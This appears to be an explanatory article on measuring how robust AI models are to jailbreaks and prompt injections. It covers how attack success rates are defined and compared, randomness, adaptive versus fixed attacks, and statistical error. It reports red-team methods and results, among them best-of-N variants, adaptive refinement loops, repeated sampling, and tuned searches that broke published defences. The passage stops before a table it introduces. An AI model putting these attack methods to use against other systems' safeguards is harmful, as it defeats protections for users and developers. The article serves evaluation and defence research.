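# Comparing the robustness of AI models when attacks are random and adapt to the target

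## Robustness testing with attacks that change on every run

Robustness testing measures how well an AI model keeps to its rules when somebody is trying to make it break them. The tester sends the model many hostile inputs and counts how often they work. Most of this testing covers two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the model should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads while working for somebody else, such as a web page or an email. Practitioners call this testing red teaming, after the military exercise in which one's own side plays the enemy.

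Developers publish such results when they release a model, and independent organisations use them to compare models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, publishes its results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its reports dated November 2026 put the chance that one attempt at a chemical-weapons jailbreak succeeds at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that has an adversarial test among its five parts, with the stated aim of helping users and decision-makers choose a model. The gap between two scores that guides such a choice sometimes reflects a difference between the models, but it can also come from luck or from how the attacks were produced.

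### From a goal to a score

In a test of an AI agent that manages a user's email, the tester first picks a goal, which is one forbidden outcome, such as the agent forwarding a private document to a stranger. The target is the model under attack together with its settings and safeguards, so the same model with and without an input filter counts as two targets. The attacker, which may be a person, a program or another language model, writes an input, here an email with instructions hidden in it. The target reads the email and responds. The input and the response together make up one attempt. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a language model, then decides whether the response achieved the goal. A fixed rule is enough in this example because it only has to check whether the document left the mailbox, but it is much harder to judge whether a page of chemistry would give a poisoner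 real help.

If an attempt fails, the attacker usually tries again until its budget runs out. The budget is a limit on attempts, computation, money or hours. A run is one fresh execution of the attacker on one goal, and it ends at the first success or when the budget runs out. A campaign is one fresh execution over the whole set of goals, during which the attacker may reuse what it learns on one goal when it attempts another.

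The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of goals that the judge counts as achieved. Some reports use the same name for the share of attempts that succeed, and the two can differ widely. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a release), Anthropic describes an attacker that had 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended thinking switched on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The ASR is therefore 0.56% if it is counted by attempt and 32.5% if it is counted by scenario. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, while studies generally compute a share of goals. Below, ASR means the share of goals unless the text says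 otherwise.

### Where chance comes in

An attack campaign's score usually changes when the campaign is repeated. *AMT-X* (2026), which presents an automated attacker that works over several turns of conversation, reports three runs of its whole procedure with identical settings, each with 42 attacks spread over six target models. The attacks fully succeeded in 66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6% of cases (28, 29 and 33 out of 42). With this much variation, two equally robust models could appear to differ by about 12 points if each were tested only once.

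Some of the variation between runs comes from the attacker's own sampling. A language model draws each next piece of text at random from a set of probabilities, so an attacker built on one writes something different each time. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports three repeats of six experiments in which only the attacker's choice of dialogue varied. The standard deviation of the ASR, a measure of how far the repeats spread around their average, ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points. These figures look typical of very small task sets, where one changed outcome moves the score by ten points or more. According to the paper, the full set of 320 tasks per model should give steadier totals. That is a reasonable expectation for the totals, but it doesn't extend to the scores for each category, which are based on fewer tasks. With human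 attackers, results also depend on who happens to take part. In the public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke at least one model.

The target's responses can also vary between runs. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) points out that the same attack on the same target may succeed on some tries and fail on others, which testers cannot see from a single try. Setting the target's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero does not reliably remove this variation on commercial services. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature zero. The repeated answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

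A judge that is itself a language model may label the same response differently from one run to the next. Monteuuis and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which seven of ten responses are clearly harmful and three are borderline, with the judge labelling each borderline response harmful half the time. The ASR can then range from 70% to 100%, with each extreme occurring one time in eight, even though the attack and the responses have not changed. In their experiments, a judge at temperature zero gave the same verdicts every time, but repeating a test cannot reveal a mistake that the judge makes on every run.

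The last source of variation is the choice of goals. A hundred goals are only a sample of the far larger number that real attackers might pursue, and another hundred, chosen just as sensibly, would contain slightly more or fewer easy ones. Repeating the campaign on the same list never reveals this variation, because the goals stay the same while everything else changes.

How much this randomness matters depends on whether the goal is to measure an attack's success rate or to rank configurations. When Monteuuis and colleagues ran their attacks with five different random seeds (the numbers that initialize the random draws), the attack success rate varied by up to 20 points in most configurations and by 50 in the worst, on a set of only ten prompts. The ranking of the configurations stayed the same. However, the targets were fairly small open models, and some of the attacks had widely different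 success rates. Randomness is more likely to change the order of two leading models that are only a few points apart.

### What the attacker learns from the target

Attackers differ in how much use they make of the target's replies, and this decides what a repeat of the test actually repeats.

A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks that the tester sends unchanged to every target. One example is the indirect prompt injection benchmark that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5 and its competitors. Its 1,130 attacks cover 28 scenarios and came from a public competition. If the tester runs the benchmark again, the attacks are identical, so only the target's sampling and perhaps the judge can change the score.

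A best-of-N attack tries up to N random variants of a request, for instance with altered spelling or capitalization, and succeeds if any one of them works. The variants differ on every run, but the attacker uses the target's responses only to decide when to stop, not to choose the next variant.

With step-by-step refinement, the attacker reads each reply, works out what went wrong and rewrites the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the common structure as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores them against the target, selects the promising ones, and updates the method that proposes the next batch. An attacker that changes its attempts in response to the target's behaviour or defence is called adaptive. This feedback helps the attacker considerably. In *GPT-Red*, a paper on OpenAI's automated red-teaming model, Wallace,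 Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) had one attacker model attack a GPT-5-series target either through independent attempts or through the same number of sequential attempts, with its earlier attempts and the target's replies in view. The sequential version broke more of the tasks, and its lead was clearest at the larger query budgets.

Some attackers also apply what they learn on one goal to the next. In another experiment, Wallace and colleagues let an attacker work through ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, remembering what had worked and choosing which task to try next. A trick it happens to find early can then succeed on several of the remaining tasks, while a campaign that misses the trick may fail on all of them. Because the ten outcomes are correlated, they are weaker evidence than outcomes from ten tasks that the attacker starts afresh. The researchers therefore ran the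 whole campaign three times from independent starting states.

### Why the usual benchmark comparison breaks

An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same questions, so if one model scores higher, the questions cannot be the reason. An adaptive attacker writes its attacks during the test, partly in response to what the target says, so two targets will never face the same attacks, and a difference in their scores may be due to the attacks. The tester can still fix the goals, the attacker's starting instructions, the budget and the judge.

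A score from such a test therefore depends on both the attacker and the target. If model A breaks less often than model B, A may be harder to break, or the attacker may be better at finding B's kind of weakness. There is some evidence for this concern. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine models, then replayed the attacks it had found against each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the other models, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the attacker had learned to tailor its approach to its target.

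The effort attackers make can also depend on the target. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports a trial in which paid human red-teamers attacked GPT-5-Mini and a hardened version of it, refining their attacks as they went. They made about 33 attempts per task on the original and 52 on the hardened version. The success rate fell from 36.2% to 11.7% per task, and from 1.5% to 0.4% per attempt. Both measures favour the hardened model, so the unequal effort doesn't change the conclusion here. If the models were closer in robustness, it could hide a real difference or make it look smaller.

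A fixed list of attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found a large gap between adaptive and static attacks on much newer models. A fixed list also puts the models used to find its attacks at a disadvantage. Anthropic marks the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the injection benchmark as not directly comparable for this reason, since the competition that supplied the attacks had included that model among its targets.

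### What a score is an estimate of

Statisticians distinguish the number they measure from the quantity they want to know, which they call the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the distinction with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know the survival rates for future patients, which the trial can only estimate. A comparison also needs estimands of the same kind, so two-year survival under one treatment can't be fairly compared with three-year survival under the other.

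An evaluation of an AI model can have one of several estimands (quantities to be estimated). Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguish performance on a fixed set of questions from performance across the wider population of similar questions. An estimand for a model under attack needs even more detail, such as "the share of goals of this kind that this attacker would achieve, with this budget, according to this judge", because "how safe the model is" leaves too much open.

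An invented example shows how far a score may be from the true value it estimates. An attacker attempts 100 goals, drawn at random from a large pool, and succeeds on 30. The standard error is the typical size of the chance difference between such a score and the true value. For a simple share it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of goals. Here that is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every evaluation score. The range within about two standard errors of the score is a 95% confidence interval, here roughly 21% to 39%. The 95% means that if many testers repeated the exercise and each computed an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

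A repeat with 100 new goals can score outside that interval by chance, because the second score has random error too. Anything from about 17 to 43 broken goals would be unremarkable. A repeat on the same 100 goals will give 30 every time if 30 of them always break and 70 never do, but the score will again vary by about 4.6 points if each goal breaks with a probability of 30%. One campaign isn't enough to distinguish these two cases. The calculation also assumes that the goals are independent, which is false when the attacker uses what it learned on one goal to attack another.

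Suppose the same test is run on a second invented model, and the attack achieves 22 of its 100 goals. The second model's score is eight points better than the first's, but the first model's own score could easily change by eight points if the test were run again. Published rankings contain many such gaps. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, re-analysed one public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. Adaptive attacks make scores harder still to compare because each model faces different attacks, so a gap in scores may not reflect a gap in robustness.

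## Deciding which success probability to compare

A tester should write down which success probability to compare before running any attacks. In an invented example, an attacker always achieves 10 of 100 goals against model A and never achieves the other 90, while against model B each independent attempt at any goal has a 2% chance of success. With one attempt per goal, the attacker achieves 10% of the goals against A and about 2% against B. With 50 attempts per goal, the attacker still achieves 10% against A, but 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, against B. Both comparisons are correct, so a tester who chooses between them after seeing the results can make either model look more robust.

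### Four success probabilities

In the formulas below, p(g) is the probability that the first attempt at goal g succeeds, and p(a, g) is the probability that a particular attack a succeeds on that goal. E is the average over all goals of the kind the tester cares about and over random variation between runs.

| Quantity | Formula | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | E[successes per run] / E[attempts per run] | What share of hostile inputs gets through? |
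| Success per goal in one attempt | E[p(g)] | How often does an attacker with a single chance succeed? |
| Success in at least one of N attempts (ASR@N) | P(at least one of attempts 1 to N succeeds), which is E[1 − (1 − p(g))^N] if attempts are independent | How often does an attacker who can keep trying succeed? |
| Success of one attack across goals | u(a) = E[p(a, g)], with a "universal" attack being one whose u(a) exceeds a set threshold | Can one person find an attack that others can reuse for almost any request? |

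Success per attempt suits an operator who expects a certain volume of hostile messages and wants to know how many will work. It equals success per goal in one attempt if every goal receives the same number of independent attempts. The two differ when the attacker stops at the first success, because most attempts then go to resistant goals. Suppose the attacker achieves one goal on the first attempt and fails in all 99 attempts at a second. The success rate is then 1% across all attempts and 50% across first attempts.

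The single-attempt success rate is the right measure for an attacker who plants one hidden instruction that an agent will read once. If the attacker can try again, the tester needs ASR@N, the probability of at least one success in N attempts, for a specified N. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that without safeguards, prompt injections against a Claude Opus 4.6 agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

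Readers can't tell from the attacker's budget which success probability a developer has reported. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment but reported the ASR as a percentage of attacks, which was 1.4% with improved safeguards. The chance that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once may be many times higher, as it was in the coding test of Claude Opus 5.

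A universal attack matters because people can use it without the skill needed to find it. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call an attack universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the goals in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, they assembled 1,000 candidate attacks at random from a pool of known techniques. Of these, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced red-teamer then assembled another 500 candidates from the same pool, of which 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal attacks as Gemini in the random set, but only 1.7 times as many in the expert's set. Because the size of the gap depends on how the tester selects candidates, a comparison of such counts has to specify the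 selection method. Neither set contained a universal attack against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the researchers left out attacks that adapt to the target.

The success probability also depends on whether a tester counts the best single attack or a collection of attacks. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran nine configurations of an attacker that refines its requests over several rounds, using 100 goals and the small open model Mistral-7B. The configurations achieved 39.7% of the goals on average. The best one achieved 69%, which is the relevant figure for someone who must commit to one configuration. Because different configurations worked on different goals, at least one succeeded on 88% of them, and this figure applies to someone who can try all nine. The 69% is probably slightly too high, since the researchers picked the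 best configuration on the same goals they used to score it. To estimate how well a chosen attack will do on new goals, a tester should select it on one set of goals and score it on another.

### Comparable probabilities and valid measurement

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a score estimates a probability defined by a success criterion, a distribution of goals and a set of attack conditions. The success criterion determines which responses count as harmful. The distribution sets which goals the result should apply to and how much weight each kind receives. The conditions cover the attacker's resources and information, and the target's settings. The definition also needs a rule for combining attempts, such as counting a goal as achieved if any of N attempts succeeds.

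For the email agent described earlier, a full statement might be "the probability that this attacker, starting afresh, gets the agent to send a private document to a stranger within 20 attempts, averaged over document-theft goals like those on the list, with the agent's default safeguards active." To compare two agents, a tester would change only the agent's name in this statement.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a comparison. The probabilities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the scores must measure them accurately, which they call measurement validity. More data can't make an incoherent comparison coherent. If one score estimates the probability of success in one attempt and another estimates it in 100, a larger sample only estimates the wrong difference more precisely.

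A precise definition can still be a poor one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", which is easy to check but has nothing to do with safety. They found a less obvious version of this problem in the goals of a large jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues. One category was meant to contain requests that break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that a helpful answer would clearly break the rules for only one of its ten requests, and would be borderline for seven and acceptable for two. A high score in that category is therefore a poor measure of how often the model breaks the rules. The judge can also undermine validity, for instance by making more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's.

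The choice of goal distribution also affects whether a difference is statistically significant. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of work by Keller and colleagues, notes that two models may differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population. A company that cares about 40 specific actions its agent must never take can treat those actions as the whole population. Somebody who wants to know which model better resists cyber misuse in general has to allow for the goals that happened to be left out.

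Attack conditions can matter more than the choice of model. In the same VentureBeat figures for Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards, but attacks succeeded in 78.6% of cases when the model operated a graphical interface. If one developer published only a coding result and another published only an interface result, readers could learn almost nothing about the two models from the gap between the results.

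This framework also helps with the problem that adaptive attackers never send two models the same inputs. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that identical procedures are neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different procedures in English and French, but it can apply the same definition to both. Similarly, an attacker may send two models entirely different messages as long as both scores estimate the same probability. But it is difficult to show that the attacker was equally well suited to both models.

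### A comparison of one response with 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example compares two attacks on one model, Llama 2 13B Chat. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation and compared it with an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Using their judge, they measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and concluded that their own attack was more effective.

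The two attacks had very different opportunities to succeed. Greedy Coordinate Gradient spends 500 steps searching for text to add to the request, and Huang and colleagues then generated a single response with the final version. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model samples its text. For this attack, they drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. They used a scoring model to pick the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it counted as a success.

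The 0.31 therefore estimates success in one attempt, while the 0.89 estimates something close to success in at least one of 392. Suppose each response has only a 1% chance of being harmful. The chance that all 392 are harmless is 0.99^392, or about 2%, so an attack that rarely works on a given attempt could still score about 0.98. We therefore can't tell from the 0.31 and the 0.89 which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would take 392 of the 500 intermediate versions produced by Greedy Coordinate Gradient and count a goal as achieved if any of them worked.

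Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts can reverse a ranking of attacks. They compared an attack based on a fictional scenario with one that repeatedly rewords the request, using 50 goals and the open model Vicuna-7B. The fictional scenario scored 32% with one response, while rewording scored 64% with up to 25. When both had at most five responses, the fictional scenario scored 66% and rewording scored 16%. The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because the researchers also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, and they ran each version only once. Still, the fictional scenario went from 32 points behind to 50 points ahead, which is a large change for 50 goals.

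The same mistake is easy to make when comparing different models under the same attack. If one developer allows its attacker one attempt and a competitor allows ten, the competitor's model will tend to look worse even if the two are equally robust.

### What repeated sampling achieves without an attack

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of Generation Exploitation's success came from the sampling settings and how much from the number of responses. They repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 with the original 100 requests, drawing 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings. This let them compare 49 tries with one try under the same setting.

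On the 13B model, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly every setting, with exceptions only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose clearly as the settings became more random. This happened because randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but moved others from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries. The researchers concluded that the higher scores came from combining random settings with many tries, not from the settings themselves. This was less clear on the 7B model, where success on a single try also rose noticeably with temperature.

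Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the original request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, most of which had about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline in which the model answered each unmodified request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline had a success rate of 31%, the best jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to the model 50 times each at temperature 2.0, a very random setting, and the judge found at least one success for 83% of them.

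The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so the gap of five points means little. The 0.83 may also be too high, because some of the requests were harmless, as the political examples show, and a model at temperature 2.0 can produce incoherent text that a judge mistakes for help. For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each at the more ordinary temperature of 0.8. A rule that looked only for the absence of refusal phrases found a success for every request. The classifier from Huang and colleagues' study, which Chouldechova and colleagues had also used, found one for 80%, and a language model with detailed scoring instructions found one for 50%. After reading the responses informally, the researchers put the figure at about 42%.

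These results cast doubt on 0.83 as an estimate of real harm, but they support the main conclusion. With a single response per request, all three of Nguyen and colleagues' judges had put the success rate at zero. Even the informal reading therefore implies that repetition alone raised the rate from zero to roughly two requests in five. A tester comparing models needs to send each one the unmodified requests as many times as the attacker may try. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether an attack succeeded because of the attacker's skill or because of repetition.

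### A stated attacker and the worst case

All the probabilities so far describe how a particular attacker or set of attacks performs on average. Worst-case robustness concerns every attack the rules of the test allow. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines it by whether any successful attack exists, regardless of whether anybody can find it. For a target with random output, one way to express worst-case vulnerability on goal g is max p(a, g), the highest success probability among all permitted attacks.

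A test can only establish a lower limit on that maximum. If an attacker succeeds on 5% of goals against model A and 20% against model B, their worst-case vulnerabilities are at least 5% and 20%, ignoring sampling error. This does not rank the models, because a better attacker might succeed on 90% of goals against A. Chen and colleagues' experiments show how far the measured success rate may be below the maximum. They attacked small open models with full access to each model and its defence. Robustness fell to nearly 0% for most defences that always process an input in the same way. It stayed between 62% and 88% for defences that randomly alter the input, but the researchers believe that the true worst-case robustness of these defences is far lower and that the randomness mainly hindered their search for successful attacks.

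Mathematical proofs can set an upper limit on an attacker's success, but the guarantees so far are narrow. Chen and colleagues proved that one randomized safety detector built on GPT-4o withstands changes to about two tokens (words or parts of words) on average. An attacker who writes a whole email can change far more than that. Comparisons of current models therefore nearly always have to rely on how well a particular attacker performs, and the conclusion should name that attacker. Despite a test in which 6,000 attempts failed, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, still advises against deploying a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

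A single verified success is also informative. It shows that a safeguard can be broken and gives the developer an example to fix, though it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exclude such work from their criticism, since much red teaming aims to find unknown weaknesses and doesn't need a rate. But a tester who ranks models by the number of flaws found can be misled, because ten known flaws in one model and three in another may only mean that people searched the first model for longer.

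### When the attack success rate is the wrong figure

If attackers eventually break every model, the final ASR no longer separates them, and the effort required may be more informative. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But an expert needed about 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. Timm and colleagues measure effort in money and estimate that random search finds a universal attack for about $58 against Grok 4.5 and $278 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Effort needs to be defined as precisely as any success rate, since an expert's time depends on who the expert is and what they already know.

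A score can also include the attacker's effort. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) treats the number of strategies an attacker tries before the first success the way medical researchers treat survival time. It plots the share of goals achieved after one strategy, two strategies and so on, and uses the area under that curve as a summary. Two models with the same final ASR then receive different scores if one fails after fewer strategies. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead gives each success less credit the more queries it took, with a penalty that grows with the square of the number of extra steps. Both summaries hide details that a reader may need. For example, a middling score under the penalty could mean a few quick successes or many slow ones. These call for different defences, so the plain success rate and the effort should be reported alongside the score.

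Some testers want to know how much an attack worsens a model's behaviour. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a "resilience gap", the share of safe responses to ordinary harmful requests minus the share when the same requests are jailbroken. Across eight open models, unsafe responses rose on average from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap isolates the effect of the jailbreak, but it is a poor guide to which model is safer. If one model goes from 1% unsafe responses to 10%, and another from 40% to 42%, the second has the smaller gap but is much more dangerous under attack. Three of the eight models tested had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected real robustness, a failure to understand the altered requests, errors by the judge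 or a tendency to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

An ASR also doesn't show which kind of harm a model is most vulnerable to, unless the goals in each category are equally difficult or match what real users ask. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the usual practice to setting a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Within a category, the ASR counts a mild policy breach the same as a working plan for a weapon, so a model with a lower ASR may still produce worse outcomes. A model that refuses everything would have an ASR of zero, so a buyer also needs to know how well each model handles legitimate requests.

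## Adapting the attack equally hard to each model

To compare one attacker's success on two models, a tester has to decide what counts as the same attacker. The tester can send both models the same attack texts, run the same algorithm with the same settings, or spend the same effort tuning the attack to each model. These choices can give different results, and each can favour one of the models.

### Same texts, same settings or same effort

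Giving every model the same attack texts shows how well each one resists attacks already in circulation, but it favours models unlike the one on which the attacks were developed. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports results on six targets for two attacks that required full access to a model's internals to develop. Their average success rates were 59% and 55%. On one target, however, the first attack succeeded 2% of the time and the second 97%, while on another the rates were 100% and 30%. Which of these two targets looks more robust therefore depends on which attack the tester transfers.

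The same bias arises when a developer tests a defence with attacks tuned on the undefended model. In a test that Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) labels non-adaptive, researchers optimized attacks against Gemini 2.0 without defences, then measured how well those attacks worked with each defence in place. A lower success rate may then only mean that the attacks didn't transfer. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), even the best transferred attacks on image classifiers typically succeed less than half the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends testing a defence both on fixed attacks that its developers had not seen and on new attacks adapted to it, because a defence may block known attacks but not others.

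Running the same algorithm with the same settings produces new attacks for each target, but the settings may suit some targets better than others. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) ran 30 published attacks at their default settings on ten models. Attacks that use the target's replies had an average success rate of 71.5% on GPT-4 and 26.8% on GPT-5.1, while attacks that draw several candidates and keep the best averaged 45.0% and 50.9%. Whether GPT-5.1 seems much more robust than GPT-4 or slightly less robust therefore depends on which kind of attack a tester uses. The default settings came from published experiments, which for 29 of the 30 attacks used GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, so these settings may also suit those models better than newer ones.

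The third option is to tune the attack separately for each target. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), three of the attack methods train a new attacker for every pairing tested. In that paper, adaptive attacks had a higher attack success rate than static ones against every type of defence. Tuning comes closest to what a determined attacker would do, but equal effort doesn't guarantee equally good attacks. A human tester who starts with model A brings that experience to model B, and a model that has been public for two years has more published weaknesses than one released last week.

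### How image defences failed

Research on image classifiers shows that a poorly adapted attack can give a very misleading picture of a model's robustness. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. The usual attack computes the gradient, which shows how to change the pixels to increase the classifier's error fastest. It takes a small step in that direction and repeats. Researchers report the classifier's accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

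*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient. This stopped the standard attack, but the adversarial examples still existed. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

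One of these results reversed the ranking of two defences. Adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples, keeps roughly 50% accuracy under attack on a standard image set. The developers of thermometer encoding combined their defence with adversarial training and reported 80%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the developers' attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own, about 20 points below adversarial training alone.

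Randomized defences looked strong for a more specific reason. One of them resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random resizing points to a change that works for that resizing, but the classifier then draws a different one. The developers attacked a small, fixed set of resizings, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over fresh random draws at every step:

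∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

Here x is the image, t is a random transformation, f is the classifier's output and k is the number of draws. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier mislabelled the image ten times out of ten. Tramèr and colleagues found the same weakness in a later defence that randomly discards pixels. Averaging over 40 draws per step reduced its accuracy from 35% to 15%.

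Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that defences should avoid randomness where possible. Tramèr and colleagues describe a randomized classifier that mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so a persistent attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong.

Attacks on language models face a similar problem because the models sample their responses at random. Suppose a candidate attack works 30% of the time. An attacker that tries each candidate once has a 70% chance of discarding this one. Trying it five times gives an 83% chance of seeing at least one success, but takes five times as many queries. An attacker that judges candidates on single responses may therefore search less effectively against a model whose responses vary more, making that model look more robust.

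By 2020, nearly all papers on image defences included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 of these defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of each, though not always to zero. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence and had not adapted it to the new one. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, which is a serious problem for testing every model with one standard attack.

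For one defence, which combined several classifiers, changing the attack's settings caused most of the drop in accuracy. Accuracy under attack was 48% in the original evaluation. Tripling the attack's step size reduced this to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 50 and then 250 reduced it to 20% and 10%. Further steps made no difference, but three repeats per image reduced accuracy to 7%. Switching to an attack that searches in a different way reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack on the remaining images reduced it to 0%.

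### Language-model defences under tuned attacks

Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern when they broke 12 language-model defences. Their tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work from four families: gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning (training an attacker by rewarding success), automated search and human red-teaming.

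The attack success rate against two defences that add instructions to the prompt rose from as low as 1% under a benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95% under the search. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. A filter called PIGuard did better than most, but the search still succeeded 71% of the time. Against MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy request, the success rate was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Small adjustments to an attack can be enough to break a defence. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack from the original evaluation of Circuit Breakers, another of the 12 defences, and reached a 100% success rate on both released models.

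Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures can't be used to rank the defences. They followed each original paper's evaluation, so the benchmarks differ, and the attack methods do too. For example, the 71% for PIGuard and the 100% for Circuit Breakers come from different tasks and different attackers.

Their appendix has more comparable results from running the same search against four models with no added defence, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

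| Model | ASR with fixed attack | ASR with search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |

Meta SecAlign is a further-trained version of Llama 3.3. It appears 30 points more robust than the original under the fixed attack, but only four points more robust under the search. GPT-5 Mini kept a clear advantage, and the search never succeeded more than 81% of the time against it with any of the added defences. The figures above 90% therefore depend partly on which model the defence was protecting. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

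### How much the settings matter

Even a single attack algorithm has settings that somebody must choose. Maple and colleagues, whose comparison of nine configurations of a refining attack came up earlier, propose two measures to accompany the best result. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

The VSM is 0 if all configurations do equally well, and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of goals that at least one configuration achieves. On Mistral-7B, the target in the earlier comparison, the VSM was 0.425. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the best configuration reached 75%, with a VSM of 0.312 and Union Coverage of 93%.

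The researchers also tested 36 configurations of a second attack, bijection learning, on three models. The last column below, taken from their full results, gives each model's ASR under the configuration that worked best on Mistral-7B.

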